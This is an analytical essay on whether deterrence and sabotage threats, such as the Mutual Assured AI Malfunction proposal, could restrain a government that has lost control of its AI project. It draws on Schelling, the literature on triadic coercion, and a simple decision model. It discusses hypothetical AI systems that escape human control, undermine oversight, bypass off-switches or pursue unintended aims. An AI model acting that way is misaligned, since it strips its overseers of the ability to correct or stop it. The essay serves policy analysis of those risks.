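# Deterring a state that may have lost control of its own AI project

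## What deterrence assumes about the government being threatened

Deterrence means persuading a government not to do something by threatening it with harm if it does. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War to prevent nuclear attack, and some strategists now argue that states could use it to restrain one another's work on advanced AI. A state that feared a rival's AI project would threaten the rival's government, which would then rein in the project to avoid the harm.

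Deterrence assumes that the threatened government can rein in its AI project, which may stop being true. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research in which AI systems design and build their successors. They think loss of control is the likely result if people start one at full speed. Other states would still have to address their threats to a government, since a government has territory, assets and a future to lose. But the AI systems they feared might no longer obey that government, or even the company or agency that built them. What a threat can achieve then depends on the government's ability to comply, meaning how far it can change the outcome that the threat is about.

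### Threats and direct force

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. A state that uses brute force takes or destroys its target, and only the opponent's strength can get in the way. A state that coerces threatens to hurt the opponent, so its success depends on what the opponent values and decides. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but a threat works only on someone who understands it and can act to avoid the pain. Schelling wrote that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle", and a motorist who bluffs his way through a junction has to hope that the other driver sees him and has control of the other car.

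A state can use brute force against an AI project by wrecking its computers, cutting its power or corrupting its software. This does not require the agreement of the host government (the government on whose territory the project runs), whereas deterrence depends on persuading that government. One attack can serve both purposes, since a strike on a datacentre destroys it and warns the government that another could be next. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the scheme in which Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, draws on both force and persuasion. But a state might be able to destroy a project even when the host government cannot be persuaded, or to frighten the government when it has no way to reach the project.

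In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling used the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act, typically by stopping or undoing something it is already doing. A state that deters can draw a line and wait, ideally forever, but a state that compels has to act first, set a deadline and make clear how far the opponent must go. The deadline must give the opponent enough time to comply, but not so much that it has no need to. Giving in to such a threat is also more humiliating than being deterred. A country that never attacked need not admit that a threat stopped it, whereas the Soviet Union could hardly pretend in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

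Much so-called AI deterrence would in practice be compellence. A government can be deterred from beginning fully automated AI research, but demanding that it halt research already under way is mostly compellence, and Schelling put demands to discontinue an activity closer to that category. The record of such demands is poor. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that threats by the United States have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and that stronger states have achieved their compellent aims in 36 percent of cases. These counts probably understate how often deterrence works, because a threat that quietly succeeds leaves little to count. They are still discouraging for compellence, and the governments in Pauly's case studies (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) were at least bargaining over weapons programmes they ran themselves.

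Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, describes deterrence as an effort to change how an opponent weighs gains and losses, either by preparing a vigorous defence or by promising painful retaliation. Strategists call the first approach denial, because it aims to convince the opponent that the venture will fail, and the second punishment. To deter a rival's bid for AI dominance, a state might use denial by persuading the rival that saboteurs will ruin the project before it yields an advantage, or punishment by threatening sanctions or attacks on something else the rival values. Denial can look like disabling the project by force, but until someone attacks the project, it depends on the rival government concluding that the project will fail and calling it off. Morgan also points out that the theorists of the 1950s and 1960s assumed that both sides were states.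 They had little reason to ask what happens when the dangerous party is something inside a state that the state does not control.

### The promise inside a threat

A threat includes a promise not to carry it out if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes that he won't be shot if he stands still. Schelling insisted that a threat is meant to give its target a choice, and a person who expects to be shot either way has none.

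Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested the idea in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Respondents read about a hypothetical confrontation with China, and the researchers varied China's relative power and its past record of restraint. People were more willing to accept China's demands when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, while a reputation for restraint made the assurance more believable. Answering a survey is very different from governing in a crisis, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how strong it is. The historical cases also support the idea. Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 and 2003 if he expected the United States to try to overthrow him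 regardless.

Pauly adds reasons why a government may expect punishment after complying, and two of them fit AI projects closely. Several states may be making threats at once, and satisfying one of them does not bind the others. A concession can also reveal information that invites further threats. If a government agreed to stop its AI project, and in doing so revealed that it had only partly managed to, it would confirm its rivals' fears.

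A government that cannot comply is in much the same position as one that does not trust the assurance that compliance will spare it. It faces punishment whatever it does, so the threat gives it no reason to choose one action over another. This is so even if the threatening state sincerely intends to show restraint once the project stops, because the government may be unable to stop it.

Schelling had already described a version of this problem when he contrasted Cuba with Vietnam. In the missile crisis, the United States knew what it wanted the Soviet Union to do, that the Soviet Union could do it, and roughly how quickly. When it bombed North Vietnam to weaken the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the South, it did not know in detail how much control the North had over them. Schelling thought the North Vietnamese government might not have known either. A state in this position ends up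 demanding a result instead of an action, and the government it threatens can try to deliver that result and fail. Schelling also warned against treating a government as a single person. Some of Hitler's generals could have been coerced even though Hitler could not, but they lacked the organisation to act on it.

He also borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from the law of accidents. When only one party can still prevent a collision, the law holds that party responsible. A strategist tries to leave the last clear chance with the opponent. A state threatening an AI project may believe it has left that chance with the host government when in fact the engineers hold it, or nobody does.

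### Who has lost control of what

Writers on AI use "loss of control" for several different failures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. It helps a state making threats to consider each link between the host government and the AI systems separately.

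The government may not control the company or agency that builds and runs the AI systems. Managers there might hide what they are doing, defy an order or move faster than officials can follow, while the systems do exactly what the managers want. This kind of problem is old, and North Vietnam's uncertain hold over the Vietcong is a fair analogy.

The laboratory may also not direct its AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. A government could own and guard the laboratory and still have this problem. Engineers who cannot steer a system may still be able to cut its power, however. In the terms of Chin and colleagues, they have lost control at one level but kept it at a higher one.

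Finally, perhaps nobody can stop the systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for a similar case, in which AI systems are under nobody's control and regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

The phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers two situations that a threat would affect very differently. In a recoverable loss of control, AI systems act against their operators' intentions, but people can still find out and stop them. In an irrecoverable one, nobody can, including the laboratory and the host government. Published definitions differ on whether the term includes the recoverable case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat loss of control as necessarily irreversible, while other prominent definitions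 imply that people have no clear way to regain control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses one of these stricter definitions, which includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control: deviation, which is fairly easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and strict loss of control, which covers permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction. Their scale mixes the size of the harm with the chance of halting it. The chance of halting it matters more for threats, so Gruetzemacher (2026), *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more useful here. It first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible, and adds that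 the impossible cases need not end in extinction. A host government might therefore survive an irrecoverable loss of control, and its rivals might still be able to punish it without affecting the AI systems.

### When a threat changes the decision

A short calculation brings these pieces together. Suppose that other states promise to punish the host government if its AI project ends in disaster. The government can stop the project or go on. Four quantities matter, all of them as the government itself sees them:

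- *c* is what stopping costs it, including the advantage it gives up.
- *k* is how much stopping lowers the chance of disaster.
- *L* is what the disaster would cost it.
- *D* is the further cost of the threatened punishment.

Write *p* for the chance of disaster if the project continues. Going on then has an expected cost of p × (L + D). Stopping costs c for certain, plus (p − k) × (L + D) for the danger that remains. Stopping is the cheaper course when

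k × (L + D) > c

The chance *p* no longer appears, so a government that thinks disaster is almost certain may still carry on if it also thinks stopping would barely help.

This example uses illustrative values of L = 100, D = 50 and c = 30, since nobody has measured such quantities for a real government. If stopping lowers the chance of disaster by a quarter (k = 0.25), the left side is 25 without the threat, which is less than c, so the government goes on. With the threat it is 37.5, which is more than c, so the government stops. The table varies *k* and keeps everything else fixed.

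| k | Left side without the threat | Left side with the threat | What the government does | Punishment needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 35 | 52.5 | Stops in either case | None |
| 0.25 | 25 | 37.5 | Stops only if threatened | More than 20 |
| 0.125 | 12.5 | 18.75 | Goes on | More than 140 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 3 | Goes on | More than 1,400 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes on | No punishment is enough |

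At k = 0.02, the punishment would have to be more than fourteen times as bad as the disaster. If the disaster is anywhere near as grave as those who warn of it expect, no state could inflict such a punishment. An irrecoverable loss of control corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

The threat can fail well before that point. Suppose that k is 0.25 when the laboratory obeys a shutdown order, and that the government gives only even odds that it will. Then k is 0.125 and the threat of 50 no longer works, although the AI systems themselves may be perfectly obedient to the laboratory. *k* can also be small for a reason that has nothing to do with control. Stopping cannot remove more danger than there is, so k is never larger than p, and a government that puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred will shrug off the same threat even with its hand on the switch. (A threat attached to the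 government's conduct, instead of to the disaster, would follow a different sum.)

A recoverable loss of control may leave *k* fairly high but raise *c*. The containment measures that Gruetzemacher considers range from isolating particular systems to shutting down national networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. If stopping now requires such measures and *c* rises from 30 to 300, then with *k* at 0.25 the disaster and the punishment together must exceed 1,200. Rivalry also raises *c*. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

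If the government doubts the assurance, the punishment *D* deters it less. Let *q* be the chance the government sees of its rivals punishing it even if no disaster happens. Only the remaining share of the punishment, 1 − q, depends on what the government does, so the condition becomes k × (L + (1 − q) × D) > c. In the example with k = 0.25, the threat works as long as q is below 0.6. Above that, the government continues even if it is certain that its rivals would carry out the threat.

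Even when everything else is in order, threats can also add only so much. With L = 100, the threat changes the decision only if k lies between 0.2 and 0.3. Below that range the government continues despite the threat, and above it the government would have stopped anyway. With L = 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.00299 and 0.003. A government that expects ruin and believes it can prevent it has little need of a foreign threat to make it stop.

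But *L* includes only the host government's own loss. If the damage would fall mostly on other countries and *L* were only 10, the government in the example would continue unless the punishment exceeded 110, and the threat of punishment would be nearly all of its reason to stop. A threat adds the most when the host government can still stop the project and expects other countries to bear most of the harm.

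## The view that the threat works before control is lost

A government that has not yet begun fully automated AI research can usually still decide not to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to make their threats during this early period. They argue that one state's attempt would endanger the others whether or not it kept control of its AI systems. A state that kept control might turn its lead into weapons that left everyone else defenceless, while systems that escaped control could threaten everyone's survival. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expected sabotage would have little reason to start.

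This argument does not require rivals to work out whether the host government is in control, which may be very hard to judge from abroad. The host government also cannot reassure them by proving that its engineers are in charge, because rivals fear a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task) that obeys a hostile government too. Only a decision not to start would address both fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, add that even allies would have reason for alarm, since a loss of control would also threaten them.

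The urgency comes from how quickly fully automated research might move. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. On paper, those copies could do as much work as a million researchers. Their argument requires only a tenfold speed-up in overall progress, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

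The same speed explains why they treat losing control as the default outcome of a full-speed attempt. While a supervisor slept for eight hours, each copy would do 800 hours of work, or about twenty ordinary working weeks. The developer could slow everything down so people could check it, but would then give up much of the lead it was racing for. This is their forecast, not an experimental result, though the arithmetic helps explain why human supervision would be thin.

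A threat is likely to work best before the research begins. At that point *k* (how much stopping lowers the chance of disaster) is at its largest, because a government that never starts avoids all the danger its own project would pose. If the same threat also restrains its rivals, the government gives up less by waiting, since nobody else can race ahead.

### Steps of sabotage and measures to keep them limited

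Hendrycks and colleagues expect attacks on a rival's AI project, which they call "maiming", to escalate in steps. First, spies find out what the rival is building. Saboteurs may then act in secret, for example by blackmailing staff to tamper with training data, or by hacking a training run so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, a state can launch open cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or on nearby power plants. The next steps are missile strikes on datacentres, followed by broader hostilities and threats to assets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether harsher measures are necessary.

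The authors think this arrangement will need care to remain stable. They want states to tell one another what each step of escalation would mean, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and to improve their cyberweapons, so that they have options short of missiles. They would put large datacentres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos. Inspections would help distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones, perhaps using AI systems that examine a rival's code and report only whether it follows the rules. Finally, they propose joint off-switches that states could use to halt a project that got out of hand.

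Some of this advice would leave a state's own AI industry exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. Delaney extends this logic in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluding that anyone who wants mutual sabotage to keep the peace should advise the United States against the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see what its AI projects are doing, and their cyberattacks would work well enough to make missiles unnecessary.

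### What remains once a project has slipped

If the threat fails and a state loses control of its AI systems, its rivals could still carry out every attack on the list, but they would now be disabling the project by force. MAIM already allows for this. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, in which a rival disrupts a project whenever it sees the project as an imminent threat, and they compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

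The gradual steps would make less sense, however, because they are meant to give a government time to back down, and that time is wasted if nobody can halt the project. A state convinced that control had been lost would want to start with the attack most likely to stop the project. The host government might still believe that it was in control, and it would see a sudden, large attack on its most valuable industry without any of the recommended warning.

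The preparations would keep some of their value after control was lost. An attacker can disable a remote, unfortified datacentre as easily as it can threaten one, and it may have learned where to aim from past inspections. An off-switch would help only if the AI systems could not bypass it.

Hendrycks and colleagues think threats can change what states intend to do, because states have much to lose, but doubt that threats will restrain terrorists and other rogue actors. They would instead limit what rogue actors can do by keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI systems out of their hands. A runaway project runs on a state's territory, but no government's intentions decide what it does next, so rivals would have to deal with its capabilities, as they would with a terrorist's. Export controls would come too late because the AI systems already have their chips, so outsiders would have to cut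 the power or destroy the machines. If a laboratory's managers still control the AI but defy their government, a threat could be aimed at them directly, since they have intentions and something to lose.

### Whether the threat would be believed

A threat of sabotage depends on what a government does, whether or not its project would have ended in disaster. Let *V* be what the government expects to gain by going ahead if nobody interferes, *s* the chance that rivals wreck the project before it pays off, and *X* the further harm that the wrecking does. Going ahead is worth (1 − s) × V − s × X, and holding back is worth nothing. The threat works when

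s × X > (1 − s) × V

If V is 100 and X is 50, rivals need more than a two-thirds chance of success. If X is 0, even a 99 percent chance is too low. A government that shared the authors' belief about losing control might see no gain in going ahead, and so need no threat to deter it. The threat matters for governments that expect to keep control or are willing to gamble.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, in effect argue that X is close to zero. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that halting a programme is essentially as bad for a government as suffering an attack, because it loses the programme either way, so it may as well continue and risk the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals should tie their threats to especially risky methods such as fully automated research. A government could then give up those methods and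 keep the rest of its AI industry, which sabotage might otherwise damage. This is a good answer if rivals would leave the rest alone. They may not be able to, because, according to MIRI, AI abilities advance together, and a new model built to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too. A government that gave up full automation might therefore still look dangerous to its rivals, who would then find it hard to keep their promise to leave the rest of its AI industry alone.

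MIRI also expects sabotage to delay projects without ending them, since developers can resume from a saved copy of a model. If a project kept half its value after an attack, even sabotage that was certain to happen would have to do more than 50 of further harm to deter the government in the example. MIRI therefore expects states to drift from denial towards punishment, attacking targets unrelated to AI and increasing the danger of war. In the tabletop exercises that its critique describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued. MIRI admits that this is a limited sample, and people take more risks in games than they do in government.

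Hendrycks and Khoja think that today's AI projects are more fragile than this, with huge datacentres, lax security, and supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. They also argue that MAIM can be useful when a rival refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research, and its refusal would confirm its intentions to everyone else. A slower race would still be worth having, but it is a much weaker result than no state daring to begin, and a state that keeps racing may still lose control of what it builds.

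The threatening state may also back down because its target can deter it, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates RAND's blunter claim that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

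Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They think it lacks clear red lines, visible attacks, reliable attribution and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about three others: whether a state could still retaliate after being attacked, whether its retaliation would succeed, and whether control over the technology is hard to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are the wrong tests, because MAIM disrupts projects before they mature and does not depend on retaliation. They say it does not depend on attribution either, since the prospect of sabotage can discourage a government even if it never learns who was responsible.

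Their reply answers part of the comparison, but it does not settle whether fear of the target's retaliation would stop the saboteur. Acting in secret would lower the risk of retaliation, but it would also undermine the bargain, because a government that cannot tell who attacked it cannot know whose demand to meet or whose promise of restraint to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to show that the rival has crossed a line, which is difficult to do anonymously.

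Control matters more here than it did for nuclear weapons, because a government can keep thousands of missiles without launching any, while an AI system may act without an order. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the chance of losing control as another reason for rivals to intervene, but a stronger motive for sabotage does not help the host government comply.

### Whether the threat would make war more likely

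States would also have to agree on when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues name fully automated research as one activity worth deterring. MIRI objects that this line is as late as a line could be, and that the research might move too quickly for rivals to notice and respond. A government could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war, a problem Wildeford and Delaney also raise. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that it is difficult to observe a rival's progress at all.

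In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give such research months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If it proved faster, states could draw their lines earlier. They also say a line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems keen to test how much damage that would take. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a government that automates a little more of its research each month may not know it has crossed a rival's line, as it would if it had blacked out a foreign city.

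MIRI also finds the plan for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspectors, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary spying and add formal verification later. This solves the problem only if spying alone gives a state enough information to make its first threats believable.

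The RAND authors worry most about mistakes. If neither side can tell when a rival's project becomes dangerous, each may grow more suspicious of the other and attack too early, a situation they call "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that bad intelligence and sudden advances could start a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They argue that without agreed steps and regular contact, frightened states would attack anyway and with less warning.

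That is persuasive if the alternative is an unmanaged race, but Mazarr proposes a different alternative. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small advances, with no single moment at which one country could seize control of the world. Under his proposal, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up with the other's progress and protect its society against misuse and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly favours making the AI industry more resilient.

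Resilience has a clear advantage when control is in doubt because it does not depend on the government that may have lost it. A promise never to attack is harder to reconcile with a runaway project. Mazarr mentions no exception for a rival whose AI systems have escaped, and without one the promise would rule out the only kind of interference that does not depend on that rival's ability to comply. With a broad exception, each side might fear that the other would use it as a pretext. If AI systems improve in small steps, as Mazarr envisions, states may see minor losses of control before any severe one, but if progress jumps, the resilience he wants may not be ready.

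Delaney tries to estimate how likely the threat is to work when the United States leads and China threatens it. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and he treats the three steps as largely independent.

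The second step counts only attacks that actually cause delay, so most of the 25 percent covers cases of compellence, in which China strikes and the United States then gives way. Delaney recognises that American leaders might hold back if they expected such an outcome, but a threat that convinced them never to begin would leave China with nothing to attack and so fall outside the definition. The last step also assumes that American leaders can stop the project once they decide to. Delaney lists a misaligned superintelligence, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, among China's reasons to fear an American project, but in that case a decision in Washington to back down might change nothing.

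### Whether any government has made the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to signal in advance what would lead them to more severe sabotage. In April 2025, MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr later wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

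In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister in charge of China's intelligence service and secret police, published a warning about American AI models in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he singled out Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen warned that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of software flaws and link them into attacks on China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

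Chen listed six kinds of risk: hostile groups using AI to spread political rumours and threaten the country's political system, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, the difficulty of governing a society that uses AI, and changes in warfare. Neither Martin nor China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports any warning from Chen that an American laboratory might lose control of its systems, or that an American superintelligence might leave China powerless. Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on those two fears.

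Chen's remedies, as China Daily describes them, were mostly domestic. He called for a platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews, new laws, and more Chinese research into chips and software. He complained that other countries were holding China back, and he opposed "hegemonism and technological barriers". As reported, he did not tell the United States what China would not tolerate or what would follow, both of which a deterrent threat would have included. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen opens by presenting AI as an industry that China must develop.

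Chinese officials know about the danger of losing control. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), the country addressed it in a safety framework in 2024 and expanded on it in 2025. Colliander (2026), in *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, also dates the concern back two years. Martin reports that the day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a new version of the framework that names loss of control as a core risk. The framework is guidance, not law. The documents treat loss of control as a problem for regulation, which is very different from warning a foreign government.

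Beijing also dismissed American calls to slow AI development, Rao (2026) reported the same week in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Delaney expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American projects, it would accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. The refusal therefore suggests that Beijing was not close to threatening sabotage in September 2026, although a government that believes it is behind may also refuse because it suspects a slowdown would keep it there. Either country could be secretly preparing sabotage, which Hendrycks and Khoja think both countries' intelligence and cyber agencies would do routinely. Secret preparations might help disable a project, but they cannot deter a government that does not know about them.

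## The view that threats fail against a government that cannot comply

On this view, threatening a government that has lost control of its AI systems is useless, because the government cannot comply even if it wants to. Carrying out the threat could also do harm by destroying institutions that had some chance of regaining control.

No government has yet been in this position with an AI project. The closest historical evidence comes from armed groups that attack one country from another. The state under attack often threatens or punishes the host government, hoping it will act against the group. The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili call this "triadic coercion", because it involves a coercing state, a host state and a group that may not obey its host.

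### Coercing states over armed groups on their soil

In the 2006 war, Israel bombed Lebanon to make a famously weak state restrain a famously strong armed movement, Hezbollah. This puzzled Pearlman and Atzili, who looked for an explanation in seventy years of Israeli practice, beginning in 1949. Their book *Triadic Coercion* (2018) examines how Israel's army and governments made decisions, and how Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority dealt with the groups on their territory. It also looks briefly at India's conflict with Pakistan and at Turkey's conflicts with its neighbours over Kurdish fighters. Pearlman and Atzili had already explained why the strategy's results varied so much in a 2012 *Security Studies* article, and the book adds an account of why states choose it.

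Pearlman and Atzili conclude that triadic coercion, in which a state pressures a host government to act against an armed group, is harder when the host is weak. Theories of conflict usually assume that weak opponents are the easiest to coerce, but here the coercing state needs the host to do something difficult. The host's leaders must be united enough to see that avoiding foreign attacks is in the national interest and competent enough to design measures against the group. They also need enough authority at home to impose those measures when they are unpopular. A host without these strengths is unlikely to suppress the violence, however powerful the coercing state is. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Pearlman and Atzili add that relations between hosts and armed groups ranged from patronage to hostility, and that a regime's concern for its own survival usually shaped these relations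 more than its professed ideology did.

Egypt is their clearest example. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, some of them to attack soldiers or civilians, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. King Farouk's monarchy and the officers who overthrew it both wanted the raids to stop, but neither had the policing power or the authority in the Gaza Strip to stop them, so the retaliation achieved little. After the Suez War of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser's political victory and domestic reforms made his regime much stronger. Egypt then took measures along the border that prevented attacks from its territory.

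The comparison is useful because the border and the coercing state stayed the same while the host's capacity changed. But as Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge, Israel's performance in the war also gave Nasser a stronger reason to avoid another fight. The earlier failures are therefore more informative than the later success. If the governments of the early 1950s already wanted to stop the raids, a lack of will cannot explain why they didn't. The later success fits the idea that a threat works only when the government is both frightened and able to comply.

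In 2006 Israel hardly considered whether Lebanon's government could comply with its demands. On 9 August, while the cabinet discussed a large ground invasion, the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, described how Israel could cut Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps, from ten percent up to a hundred. He reportedly called this the strongest signal he knew to make Lebanon take responsibility. When a minister asked whether the government in Beirut could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly answered that this "is not my business".

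His plan resembles the gradual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for AI projects, and it has the same weakness when the government cannot comply.

India's experience is broadly similar to Israel's. A review in South Asian Voices, which publishes policy analysis on the region, applies the book's theory to two further cases. In the 1990s, militants fighting India moved their bases to Bhutan, whose government at first ignored them and may have had too weak an army to remove them. From 1999 India made clear that it would not accept their presence, and the militants began to endanger Bhutan's own stability. Bhutan strengthened its army with Indian training, and in December 2003 it drove the militants out in its first military operation in 140 years.

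The reviewer counts this as successful coercion of a strong regime, though India used diplomatic pressure without attacking Bhutan or imposing sanctions. India also helped build the capacity Bhutan needed. The case is therefore better evidence that capacity matters than that threats work.

The other case comes from the 1980s, when Pakistan's intelligence service was supporting Sikh separatists in India. India answered with covert attacks inside Pakistan, and the two countries' intelligence chiefs agreed to stop. The reviewer attributes the agreement to General Zia-ul-Haq's firm hold over Pakistan as its military ruler. But the agreement required a state agency to end its own operations, which is much easier than subduing an independent group.

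India's renewed pressure on Pakistan in 2001 and 2008 failed. According to the reviewer, Pearlman and Atzili blame a weak regime whose intelligence agencies kept helping militants the state had banned. A government would be in a similar position if an AI company or agency carried on after the government had ordered it to stop. But a hostile neighbour might suspect that Pakistan's leaders were content to be disobeyed.

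This suspicion is hard to dispel, because a state can secretly resume its support for a rebel group. In *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining*, Schultz (2010) modelled bargaining over policies that one side can change covertly, and compared the model with the record of states backing rebels against one another. When a state supported another's rebels, the two were substantially more likely to clash militarily, and their clashes were deadlier and more likely to recur. Schultz concludes that agreements to end such support are unlikely to reduce the violence unless they come with monitoring or with concessions from the state that made the threat. Schultz studied governments that cheat, but a rival that cannot tell cheating from incapacity will respond to both in the same way.

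Some scholars explain the failures by what the host would lose by complying. Fraiman's *Not in your backyard* (2014) compares Israel's pressure on Jordan over Palestinian fighters with Turkey's pressure on Syria and on Iraqi Kurdistan over the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). She argues that a host weighs the group's value or danger to its foreign policy against the risk of a long domestic fight with the group. In the earlier calculation's terms, Fraiman concentrates on *c*, what the government loses by stopping, and Pearlman and Atzili on *k*, how much stopping achieves. A large enough payment or threat can outweigh a high *c* but cannot make up for a *k* of zero.

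*Goliath's Curse*, an article on threats against much weaker states, suggests a third reason for failure. A government may refuse a demand it could easily meet because giving in to an aggressor could earn it a reputation for doing so. If the threatening state recognises this problem, it can compensate by demanding less or offering side payments. Concern for reputation may well explain some failed threats, but it explains little about Egypt in the early 1950s, because the governments there wanted the same result as Israel.

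A coercing state might also be choosing the wrong intermediary. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) treats the strategy as a search for leverage, in which a state that cannot hurt its real target coerces a third party that can. Israel failed in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah, but Nazi Germany got Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. In the two successful cases, the intermediaries did not govern the target's territory. By the same reasoning, a foreign chip supplier or cloud company could have the most leverage over a runaway AI project, and a state that threatened only the host government might overlook it.

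### Why states threaten weak hosts anyway

If coercing weak hosts so rarely works, it is odd that states keep trying. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to strategic culture, the beliefs and habits that lead a country's leaders to regard force as the proper response whether or not it works. They argue that in 2006 Israeli commanders treated restoring deterrence as a goal in itself and did not spell out how the strikes would achieve it. Shimon Peres, then deputy prime minister, asked his colleagues to think through how their opponents would respond and what Israel would do next. Halutz and the prime minister reportedly dismissed the suggestion.

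Pearlman and Atzili found no sign that anyone at the time had weighed the alternatives to war, and they offer a rough version of that calculation. Hezbollah had killed about four Israelis a year in the six years before the war, and the war killed 165. At the earlier rate, that many deaths would have taken about forty years. Pearlman and Atzili concede that the attacks might have become more or less frequent without a war.

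Israel's planners also paid little attention to divisions within Lebanon. Nabih Berri, the speaker of parliament and leader of Amal, a Shiite rival of Hezbollah, reportedly sent a secret promise to stay neutral if Israel left his movement alone, but Israel attacked Amal anyway. The army had earlier planned to direct the pressure at Syria, and in later plans it shifted that pressure almost automatically to Lebanon. Many Israelis also thought the policy was fair because they believed the Lebanese state owed Israel a quiet border after its withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000.

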